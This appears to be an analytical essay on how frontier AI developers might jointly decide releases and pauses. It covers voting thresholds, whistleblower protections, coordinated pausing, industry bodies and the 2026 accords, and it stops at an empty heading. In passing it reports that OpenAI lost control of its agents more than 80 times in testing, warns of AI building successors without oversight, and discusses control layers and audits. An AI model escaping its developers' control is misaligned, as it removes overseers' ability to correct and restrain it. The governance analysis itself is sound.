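The people who produced an estimate are the most likely to know if a company has misreported it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

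The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the legislature's analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors. An embedded evaluator on another organisation's payroll would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, and New York's covers many contractors.

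SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to a committee of rival developers. An employee who told the committee that the company's real estimate was 20% would therefore take a considerable risk. Developers who set up a joint procedure should promise in writing not to retaliate against anyone who corrects a figure, and should name an independent person to receive such reports.

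### Leaving out the interested party

A group could also exclude the developer that wants to act from the vote. Courts and public committees often exclude members who have a financial interest. A 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues of votes by the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in most votes, but would not have changed which side had the majority. Excluding one member would have a larger effect in a group of only five voters.

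Excluding the applicant's estimate would make the decision worse in the running example. If the applicant is the developer with the 20% estimate, the group would discard its best-informed warning and the release would go ahead, just as it would if that developer withdrew from the pool. A better rule is to count the applicant's estimate only if it raises the pooled figure. An honest 20% would then still block the release, and a falsely low estimate could not lower the result. The applicant could still understate its concern, as in the earlier example where it said 5%, so the group would also need to see the applicant's evidence.

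Rival developers also have a commercial stake, so a group that excludes everyone with one would include no developers. Developers can still supply test results and reasons, but people with nothing to gain should use them to estimate the risk.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

US aviation has persuaded competitors and their staff to share embarrassing information for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

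The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes names and other details that identify the people involved. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty for a pilot with no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

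Pilots therefore have an interest in reporting and very little to gain from a false report. Their reports describe events rather than probabilities, and don't affect whether a competitor may fly. NASA doesn't verify most reports, so it is hard to say how honest they are. It also warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight-recorder data, which don't depend on anyone's honesty, through a programme that MITRE, a non-profit, runs.

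AI developers have weaker reasons to be open about incidents. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records, but neither state offers a waiver to a company that reports its own mistake. OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state then cited that figure in its lawsuit. Other developers will have noticed, even though OpenAI made the admission during an investigation and not in a voluntary report.

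A waiver for prompt reports of accidental failures, with aviation's exceptions for deliberate violations and serious harm, would probably lead developers to report more incidents. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a group of five developers could often guess which of them a report described. The waiver also wouldn't discourage developers from skewing the estimates that decide a release, since they would still benefit from getting the answer they wanted.

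## Choosing between a veto, a majority and a supermajority

Developers can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to go ahead, so they need a rule for making a joint decision. Under a k-of-n rule, an action goes ahead only if at least k of the n voters approve it. With five developers, k = 1 lets each act alone, k = 3 requires a majority, k = 4 requires a supermajority, and k = 5 gives each a veto.

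### All five rules compared

In the running example of five developers with independent errors, each approves an action worth −1 with probability p = 16% and an action worth +1 with probability 84%. The chance that at least k of the five approve the harmful action is

P(k) = Σ C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j), summed from j = k to 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j developers out of five.

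| Approvals needed | False approval (action worth −1) | False refusal (action worth +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. This removes the bias towards action because height is unrelated to optimism, but a lone decision-maker still makes each type of mistake 16% of the time. A majority vote cuts both rates to about 3%.

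The improvement follows from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Here accuracy rises from 84% with one developer to 93% with three, 97% with five and 98.5% with seven. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem, because the highest estimate in a group gets worse as the group grows.

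### Which threshold is best

Condorcet's theorem treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false approval costs C times as much as a false refusal, and that half of all proposals are harmful. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the decision only when exactly k developers approve. The change is worth making if, in that situation, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, which is the case when

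C > ((1 − p) / p)^(2k − 5) = 5.3^(2k − 5).

The right-hand side is 5.3 for k = 3, 149 for k = 4, and about 4,200 for k = 5. A majority is therefore best up to a cost ratio of about 5, four votes from there to about 150, and unanimity from there to about 4,200. Above that, the group should refuse the action even if all five approve it.

The values −1 and +1 would by themselves make a false approval and a false refusal equally bad. In this calculation they determine only how easily developers can tell harmful actions from good ones. The harm from each mistake can be quite different, particularly if a refused developer can apply again and nobody can reverse an approval. If a false refusal has a weight of 1 and a false approval a weight of 20, the weighted error rates add up to 0.65 for a majority, 0.24 for four votes and 0.58 for unanimity. The total for unanimity, where each member has a veto,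 would be more than twice that for a four-fifths rule, even though the group regards false approval as 20 times worse.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the general version of this condition for committees that choose projects. The general version also accounts for the proportion of proposals that are bad. If only two in 100 are harmful, as in the earlier example of an overlong list, every cut-off is 49 times higher, and a majority remains best up to a ratio of about 260. A group that screens out obviously harmless proposals before voting should therefore use a stricter rule than a group that votes on everything.

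The exponent 2k − 5 is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals when exactly k developers approve. Whatever the size of the group, a lead of one vote multiplies the odds that the action is good by 5.3, and a lead of three multiplies them by 149. Five approvals out of seven are therefore equivalent to four out of five, since both are leads of three. Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by only half the number of new members when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely.

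Both ends of the table are usually bad choices. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared a system in which either of two decision-makers can accept a project with one in which both must. An earlier version of the paper (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) showed that the first system accepts more good and bad projects. Neither system is therefore better in general. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that organisations built on either extreme usually make worse decisions than they could.

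A veto does save work. If five developers review an action in turn and stop at the first refusal, they need an average of 1.2 reviews for a harmful action and 3.6 for a good one. A vote in which everyone takes part always needs five.

### Shared errors, unequal skill and strict voters

These thresholds assume that errors are independent, which is the least realistic part of the model. If the developers share half of the variance, the false approval rates for k = 1 to 5 become 41%, 21%, 11%, 4.7% and 1.5%, and the false refusal rates are the same list reversed. Each additional vote is weaker evidence because it partly repeats the others, so the cut-offs fall to 1.8, 6.3 and 39. At a cost ratio of 20, the best rule changes from four votes to unanimity. At a ratio of 50, the group should refuse the action whatever the vote, until it has evidence from someone who doesn't share the developers'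 assumptions.

This is the best argument for a veto, but a veto doesn't help when all five assessors overlook the same danger. In that case, adding an assessor from another field would help more than a stricter threshold.

Votes, like risk estimates, should count equally until the members have a record to compare, because a group that guesses the weights wrongly could do worse than one with equal votes. After that, more accurate members should have more weight. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that an independent voter who is right with probability a should have a weight proportional to the logarithm of a / (1 − a). A developer whose errors are twice as large as the others' is right 69% of the time and should get about half a vote, while one whose errors are half as large is right 98% of the time and should get a little over two.

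Developers may also be cautious in their own votes. If each approves only when its estimate is above 0.5, instead of above zero, a majority vote produces 0.3% false approvals and 17% false refusals. These rates are almost the same as those of a four-vote rule when developers approve any estimate above zero. If cautious developers also use a four-vote rule, the group refuses 49% of good actions, and if they require unanimity, it refuses 84%. The members therefore need to agree on whether to put the caution in each vote or in the number of votes required. Putting it in the number of votes required is better because everyone can see it there.

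### Voting against one's own evidence

So far each developer has voted for what its own evidence suggests. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a unanimity rule can give voters a reason to vote against their own evidence. They studied juries that can convict only if every juror agrees, a rule with the same structure as requiring every developer to approve a release.

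Suppose that all five must approve, that both mistakes are equally costly, and that one developer's own tests look bad. Its vote matters only if the other four approve, since any one of them can block the action. If those four are voting on their own evidence, their approvals multiply the odds that the action is good by 5.3^4, and the developer's bad result divides them by 5.3, leaving odds of 149 to 1 in favour. The developer should therefore conclude that its own tests are misleading and vote to approve.

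If every developer reasoned like this, all five would approve everything and the approvals would carry no information. In equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing its behaviour, those with bad evidence approve 54% of the time. The group then approves 8.5% of harmful actions and refuses 32% of good ones. An honest majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds, even though vetoes are supposed to prevent harmful approvals. Adding members can increase harmful approvals, since a group of three developers reasoning the same way approves 5.7% of harmful actions.

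The problem is smaller if false approvals cost more. At a cost ratio of 20, developers with bad evidence would approve 13% of the time, and the group would approve 0.14% of harmful actions, which is still 14 times the rate under honest voting. Above a ratio of 149, honest voting is the best strategy. More generally, honest voting is an equilibrium whenever the group uses the threshold that fits its costs and its members agree on those costs. That threshold is four votes at a ratio of 20 and a majority at a ratio of 1.

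### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking to each other. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds either a possible mistrial or a non-binding vote before the binding one, and finds conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly. If all five developers first reveal their test results, none has to guess what the others' approvals mean. A developer whose own result is bad can see whether four good results from the others outweigh it.

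*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) showed that, with discussion, a wide range of voting rules can produce the same outcomes. Once people have shared their information, they can all vote for the option it supports, and no single vote then changes the result. Unanimity is the exception, because one dissenter can still block a proposal that everyone else supports.

Laboratory results partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people in groups of three or six and asked them which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. Groups needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for guilt, and some held a straw poll first.

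Without a straw poll, people under the unanimity rule voted to convict against their own evidence 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%, so the voters were reasoning strategically, if imperfectly. Contrary to the theory, however, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority voting. On this evidence, strategic voting would weaken a developer's veto, but the veto would still be at least as good as a majority vote at stopping harmful actions.

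*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups of nine. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different results. When people could exchange messages, those differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule. Participants mostly revealed their private information, even when they had theoretical reasons to hide it.

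Expecting the same of companies would be risky. In a later experiment, *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, most of the unsophisticated participants consistently told the truth, while the sophisticated ones consistently lied. Frontier developers can hire sophisticated people, so they should exchange signed test results before the meeting to make the discussion depend less on anyone's honesty.

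The voting rule also affects how long people keep looking for evidence. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can vote now or keep investigating, and finds that majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members than a supermajority. Three developers eager to launch can end the inquiry under a majority rule, but under a four-vote rule they must persuade one more. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. However, Feddersen, quoted in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), said that unanimity itself seems to promote discussion less well than some people thought.

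### How people use a veto

In the models, voters want the right answer, but a veto is also valuable to someone with other aims. From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid deputies to do so. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no legislation. The country abolished the veto in 1791, after its neighbours had taken part of its territory.

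A member can also sell its consent. In December 2023, the European Union's leaders had to agree unanimously to open membership talks with Ukraine, and Hungary opposed the talks. The day before the decision, the European Commission released about €10 billion it had withheld from Hungary. Hungary's prime minister then left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the talks. He blocked a separate €50 billion aid package for Ukraine until the following February. The Commission said it had released Hungary's money because the country had reformed its courts, but the European Parliament later sued the Commission over the payment.

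A developer could use a veto over a rival's release in much the same way, for example to obtain computing capacity or to delay the release until its own product catches up. If one of the five developers always votes no, a unanimity rule blocks every proposal. A four-vote rule blocks half of the good proposals, because all four remaining developers must approve, and a majority rule blocks 12% of them.

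On the other hand, vetoes protect well against developers who trade approvals. If the applicant and one ally always vote yes, a majority rule lets through 40% of harmful actions, because only one of the other three has to make a mistake. Requiring four votes reduces this to 7%, and requiring unanimity reduces it to 0.4%. It is hard to say in advance which kind of abuse is more likely, but requiring four votes limits both reasonably well.

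### Who votes

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among everyone able to take the action. They note that this group is usually easy to identify but may be biased. Suppose ten companies consider developing a dangerous ability and five decide against it. If only the five that went ahead can vote, the vote excludes the companies most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues add that there may be moral reasons to include people the action would affect.

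The applicant should not have a vote, because it has already shown its preference by applying and would almost always vote yes. World trade rules had the same flaw before 1995, when a country that lost a dispute could block the adoption of the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

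Without the applicant, four developers remain. If three of them must approve, the group lets through 1.4% of harmful actions and refuses 12% of good ones. If all four must approve, it lets through 0.06% of harmful actions but refuses half of the good ones. Four voters have no option between these two rules, which is a practical reason to add outsiders. If three independent assessors join and five of the seven voters must approve, the group lets through 0.16% of harmful actions and refuses 8.5% of good ones. Both rates are lower than when four out of five must approve. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because it requires outsiders who are as accurate as the developers and make different mistakes. Still, a rival with a commercial motive would have less influence among seven voters than among four.

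Each voter should also accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to carry out a climate project. One wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that the others may have good reason to exclude that nation from the vote. The same would apply to a developer that wanted a say over its rivals' releases without giving them a say over its own.

New entrants need a published route to membership, or the existing members could keep them out for commercial reasons. A developer could join automatically once its models reach a stated capability and it agrees to be bound. The agreement should specify in advance how the number of approvals required changes as members join. At a cost ratio of 20, the formula gives three approvals for four members, four for five or six members, and five for seven.

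The same sequence works for members with a conflict of interest, who should leave the count before the vote. An ordinary abstention on an irreversible action should instead count as a failure to approve. If it only reduced the number of votes needed, a worried developer could abstain, let a dangerous action through and avoid responsibility for the outcome.

### No decision, expiry and appeal

The agreement also needs a default for when the group fails to decide, because members miss the deadline or ask for one more test. For an irreversible action, that default has to be refusal. Merger review in the United States uses the opposite default. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead if it has not intervened. Automatic approval is tolerable there because a court can break up a merged company later.

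But that default lets any opponent block an action by delaying the vote. A deadline for voting, perhaps 30 days after the testers deliver their results, would limit this. If too few members had voted by then, substitutes named in advance would take over the decision.

An approval should apply to one version of a model and one kind of release, and should lapse if the developer hasn't acted within a few months. Refusals should lapse too, perhaps after six months or a year. By then, better safeguards may have made the model safer, or someone else may have published an equally capable one, so that continuing to refuse would no longer protect anyone.

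Repeated applications make it more likely that a harmful action will be approved. If developers formed a fresh opinion each time, an applicant that tried eight times would win a majority for a harmful action 22% of the time, compared with 3.1% for one attempt. Under a four-vote rule, eight attempts would succeed 2.2% of the time. Real voters remember their earlier reasons, so the figures for eight attempts are too high, but the added risk is still a reason to require new evidence for a repeat application.

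Appeals can prevent many false refusals while adding few false approvals, provided that different people hear them. For example, if four of five voters must approve, a refused applicant could take the case to a second panel with the same rule and independent errors. The first panel refuses 18% of good actions and the second refuses 18% of those, so the final rate is 3.3%. False approvals rise from 0.28% to 0.55%. A majority vote has a similar rate of false refusals but more than five times as many false approvals. Most of the benefit disappears if the same five people vote again, so the second panel needs its own experts, and there may not be many who are both qualified and independent.

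### Does a veto block too much good?

The broadest objection to joint decisions is that they suppress people who turn out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would historically have done more good than harm. In their 2013 version, the principle would apparently have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this implication embarrassing and left Galileo out of the 2016 version.

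The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of deference would discourage them further. It grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but says that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning loners are a minor factor. It concludes that anyone who opposes an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

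Not all of the essay's examples support applying its conclusion to irreversible actions. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, a practice a hospital could have stopped at any time. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack. He refused to contribute to an irreversible step, which is what a veto is for. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who were not trying to serve the common good, so the model of the curse doesn't apply to them.

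Daniel Ellsberg is a better example for the essay, because a leak is irreversible. But the officials whose votes would have stopped him had their own reasons to keep the Pentagon Papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have supported him. His case therefore counts against letting only insiders vote, as happens when developers decide on their own releases.

In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that lone action might have turned out well through luck. Many separate decisions to pursue science could amount to one large bet on innovation that happened to win. This is possible but hard to test. History is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that ended civilisation. One commenter on the essay argues that earlier inventors mostly affected only the timing of inventions, since someone else would soon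 have made the machine gun, for example, whereas some future inventions could permanently decide humanity's fate. Another replies that people in every age could have said this about their own time.

Developers can choose a voting rule without settling that dispute. Suppose a false refusal delays a good release by six months and loses a tenth of its benefit, while a false approval does permanent harm as large as the full benefit. The false approval is then 10 times as harmful, which favours requiring four votes out of five. If the delay does lasting damage, for example because attackers already have the same ability and defenders are waiting for the model, the two errors may be about equally harmful, and a majority is better. Unanimity makes sense only if a false approval is more than 149 times as harmful, or if the developers largely share the same errors, so the essay is right to object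 to vetoes as a general rule.

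## Letting an industry body decide

A vote among developers needs an organisation to call it, share the evidence and enforce the result. Developers could set up that organisation without waiting for a law. They already have the Frontier Model Forum, which has no power over releases, and in 2026 three of them began planning a second body whose powers are still undecided.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

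Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All member firms signed its voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum plans to try similar exchanges with frontier companies outside its membership.

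The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Cooperation came fairly easily because copying hurts all three companies commercially, whereas a dispute over a release would set one member against the others.

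The Forum's warnings can still improve a developer's own judgment, but nothing public about the agreement requires a company to act on a warning. If one member reports that a certain kind of model can help people build weapons, another can release a similar model the next day without breaking any Forum rule.

### A pause that spreads between developers

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for giving such warnings some force. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop the same kind of work when an agreed condition is met. The proposed scheme has five steps.

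1. Developers or outside testers examine each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
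5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard, which could be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

Nobody can restrict access to open weights, so Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models at all. The scheme therefore amounts to a standing ban on the least reversible step instead of a case-by-case decision.

Alaga and Schuett do not define what counts as a similar model. A rival could compare its own model with the failed one only if it knew the other's size, training data and design, which companies guard closely. An auditor with access to both models could make the comparison without revealing those details to either company.

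False alarms are another difficulty, because one failed test stops everyone. Suppose five developers each submit four harmless models a year, and each model has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one needless pause during the year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a second tester with independent errors had to confirm every failure, the chance would fall to about 5%. However, more of the dangerous models would also pass. If each tester catches 90% of them, only 81% would fail both tests. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer of the failed model to stop at once and for its rivals to stop only if the second tester confirms the failure.

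### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has control.

| Version | Who starts a pause? | Who ends it? | What holds developers to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, after a failed test becomes public | Each developer for itself | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Agreement among developers | The developer whose model fails an outside test, by notifying the others | The developers together | Contract penalties |
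| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Contracts with the auditor, who has access to the models |
| Legal requirement | The regulator, after an auditor's test | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Fines |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to arrange and the weakest. Each developer can choose lenient tests, and a single developer that ignores the pressure to pause may cause serious harm. Alaga and Schuett regard it as a stopgap until something better exists.

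A contract is firmer, but in many countries a court is unlikely to force a company to keep a promise of this kind, so a developer could break it and pay the penalty. If an early release is worth $100 million, a developer that pays a $50 million penalty still gains $50 million. Developers would also have to agree on when to end a pause. The rivals of the company whose model failed will probably want to resume before that company does, while a company that is behind may want the pause to last until it catches up.

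The version with a common auditor seems most promising to Alaga and Schuett. The auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to every model, and no developer decides when its rivals may restart. But companies might hesitate to let one auditor make decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. A mistake by that auditor would also affect all of them, as with any shared test. METR, which has assessed four rival developers on the same questions, is an obvious candidate, although it has never had the authority to stop their work.

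The Forum could run a variant of the contract in which each member promises the Forum, instead of its rivals, to pause when any member's model fails. Alaga and Schuett recommended in 2023 that the Forum make this promise a condition of membership. The priorities that the Forum published in February 2026 cover wider information sharing and don't include such a condition. Even if they did, the Forum's natural sanction would be expulsion, and losing the Forum's warnings might not do much to deter a company about to release a very profitable model.

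*Response to Coordinated pausing* objected that developers afraid of falling behind would need clearer reasons to accept the drawbacks of pausing. In 2026, several developers began to give such reasons themselves.

### From a staff petition to a standards body

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published an essay by its in-house institute about a verified pause in AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

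In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

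The chief executives followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that some of the coordination he wanted would need government support for legal reasons.

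Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeal would otherwise look like a bid to capture the regulators.

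Other executives refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its own models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said that market forces were enough. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep each other honest. Rivals could then object to a release, though apparently not block it.

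On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been talking privately for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. By 20 September, however, four consumers had sued over the alleged slowdown agreement. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the companies' plan to Hassabis's proposal for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

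Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out, and that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. Li (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that a draft White House order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first.

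FINRA is an awkward model for a body without legal backing. American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary standards body could keep releasing models.

### The White House accord

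On 14 September, President Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a hoax. Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page document calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

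1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

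Every layer operates within a single company. If Google's auditor found that Google's controls were failing, it would report to a committee of Google's board. The other signatories would have no right to see the report or to object to the release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but they have no vote on one another's models. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

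The accord could still reduce the unilateralist's curse, because a company with better information makes fewer mistakes. In the running example, when five developers decide alone, at least one takes an action worth −1 in 58% of cases. If the audits halved each developer's error, each would take the action only 2.3% of the time, and the chance that any of them did would fall to 11%. The audits would probably help less than this, because an auditor who confirms that a company's monitoring works hasn't necessarily judged whether the next release is wise, and audits would do little about errors that all the companies share.

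### When one company stops alone

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 were decisions by single companies. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also acted alone when it paused general releases and delayed its next training run in November.

Both companies did roughly what the second step of the coordinated pausing scheme requires. Neither pause triggered the third step, because no agreement obliged anyone else to stop. Each company decided for itself when to start again. Acting alone is adequate if the problem is specific to one company, such as a badly isolated test environment, but not if rivals are building models with the same fault, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the same few months. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it,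 which is essentially the third step without enforcement.

A pause by a single developer does little to reduce the curse. If one of the five developers, chosen at random, stops, the chance that any developer takes the harmful action falls only from 58% to 50%. But the most worried developer is more likely than the others to stop, and if it is the one that does, the chance stays at 58% because the most optimistic developer can still act. A lone pause may help in other ways, by giving the company time to fix its model and by showing rivals that a company can withstand a pause.

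Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole was neither feasible nor desirable, and argued for slowing it down. A slowdown is harder to enforce than a stop. An inspector can see whether a training run has started, but needs a measure of progress to judge whether a company is progressing faster than agreed, and every available measure has flaws.

### How to check a pause

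How easily outsiders can check a pause depends on what the developers have promised to stop. Anyone can see whether a company has publicly released a new model. Training is harder to observe, because a data centre uses large amounts of electricity whether it is training a model or serving customers. Research is harder still, since a small experiment looks much like ordinary work.

Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside party the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. These evaluators could compare a company's promises with records of which jobs its computers are running. This kind of access is possible, since METR's study of Anthropic's research speed already used internal data on computing and staff. According to Huamani, OpenAI has also committed to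 embedded evaluators.

Evaluators wouldn't have to inspect every computing job. Suppose they examine a random 5% of a company's jobs and recognise any forbidden work they see. A secret training run split into 50 jobs would escape them only 8% of the time, while a small experiment run as a single job would escape 95% of the time. A pause on large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a pause on research. This assumes that evaluators see a complete list of jobs. A company could rent computers elsewhere under another name, so evaluators would also need its bills from cloud providers.

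None of this works in a country that won't admit the inspectors. The July statement asked governments to help develop tools for controlling the pace internationally, which suggests its signatories didn't think adequate ones existed.

### Developers who stay outside

If only two of the five developers join an industry body that never makes a mistake, there is still a 40% chance that one of the other three takes the harmful action.

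This figure assumes that the outsiders are as careful as the members. That is unlikely, because a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to join, so a voluntary body tends to restrain the companies that least need it. If each of the three outsiders overrates the action by half a unit, the chance that at least one acts rises to 67%. In the worst case, the most optimistic of the five always stays outside, and the chance is 58%, the same as if the body didn't exist.

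The planned standards authority may initially leave out the companies most likely to publish dangerous weights. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among those it evaluates at first, although they could come under its standards if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry instead that the authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers without a say in the standards.

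Outsiders also limit how long members can wait without falling behind. If the nearest outsider is four months behind, a pause of ten months gives the world at most four months in which nobody has the new ability. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since projects there would otherwise pull ahead. The limit is somewhat looser if the outsiders depend on the leaders' work. A developer that relies on distilling other companies' models or on reading their published research will slow down when those companies stop releasing both. This is a practical reason for the coordinated pausing scheme to cover access and publications as well as training.

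### How nuclear operators police one another

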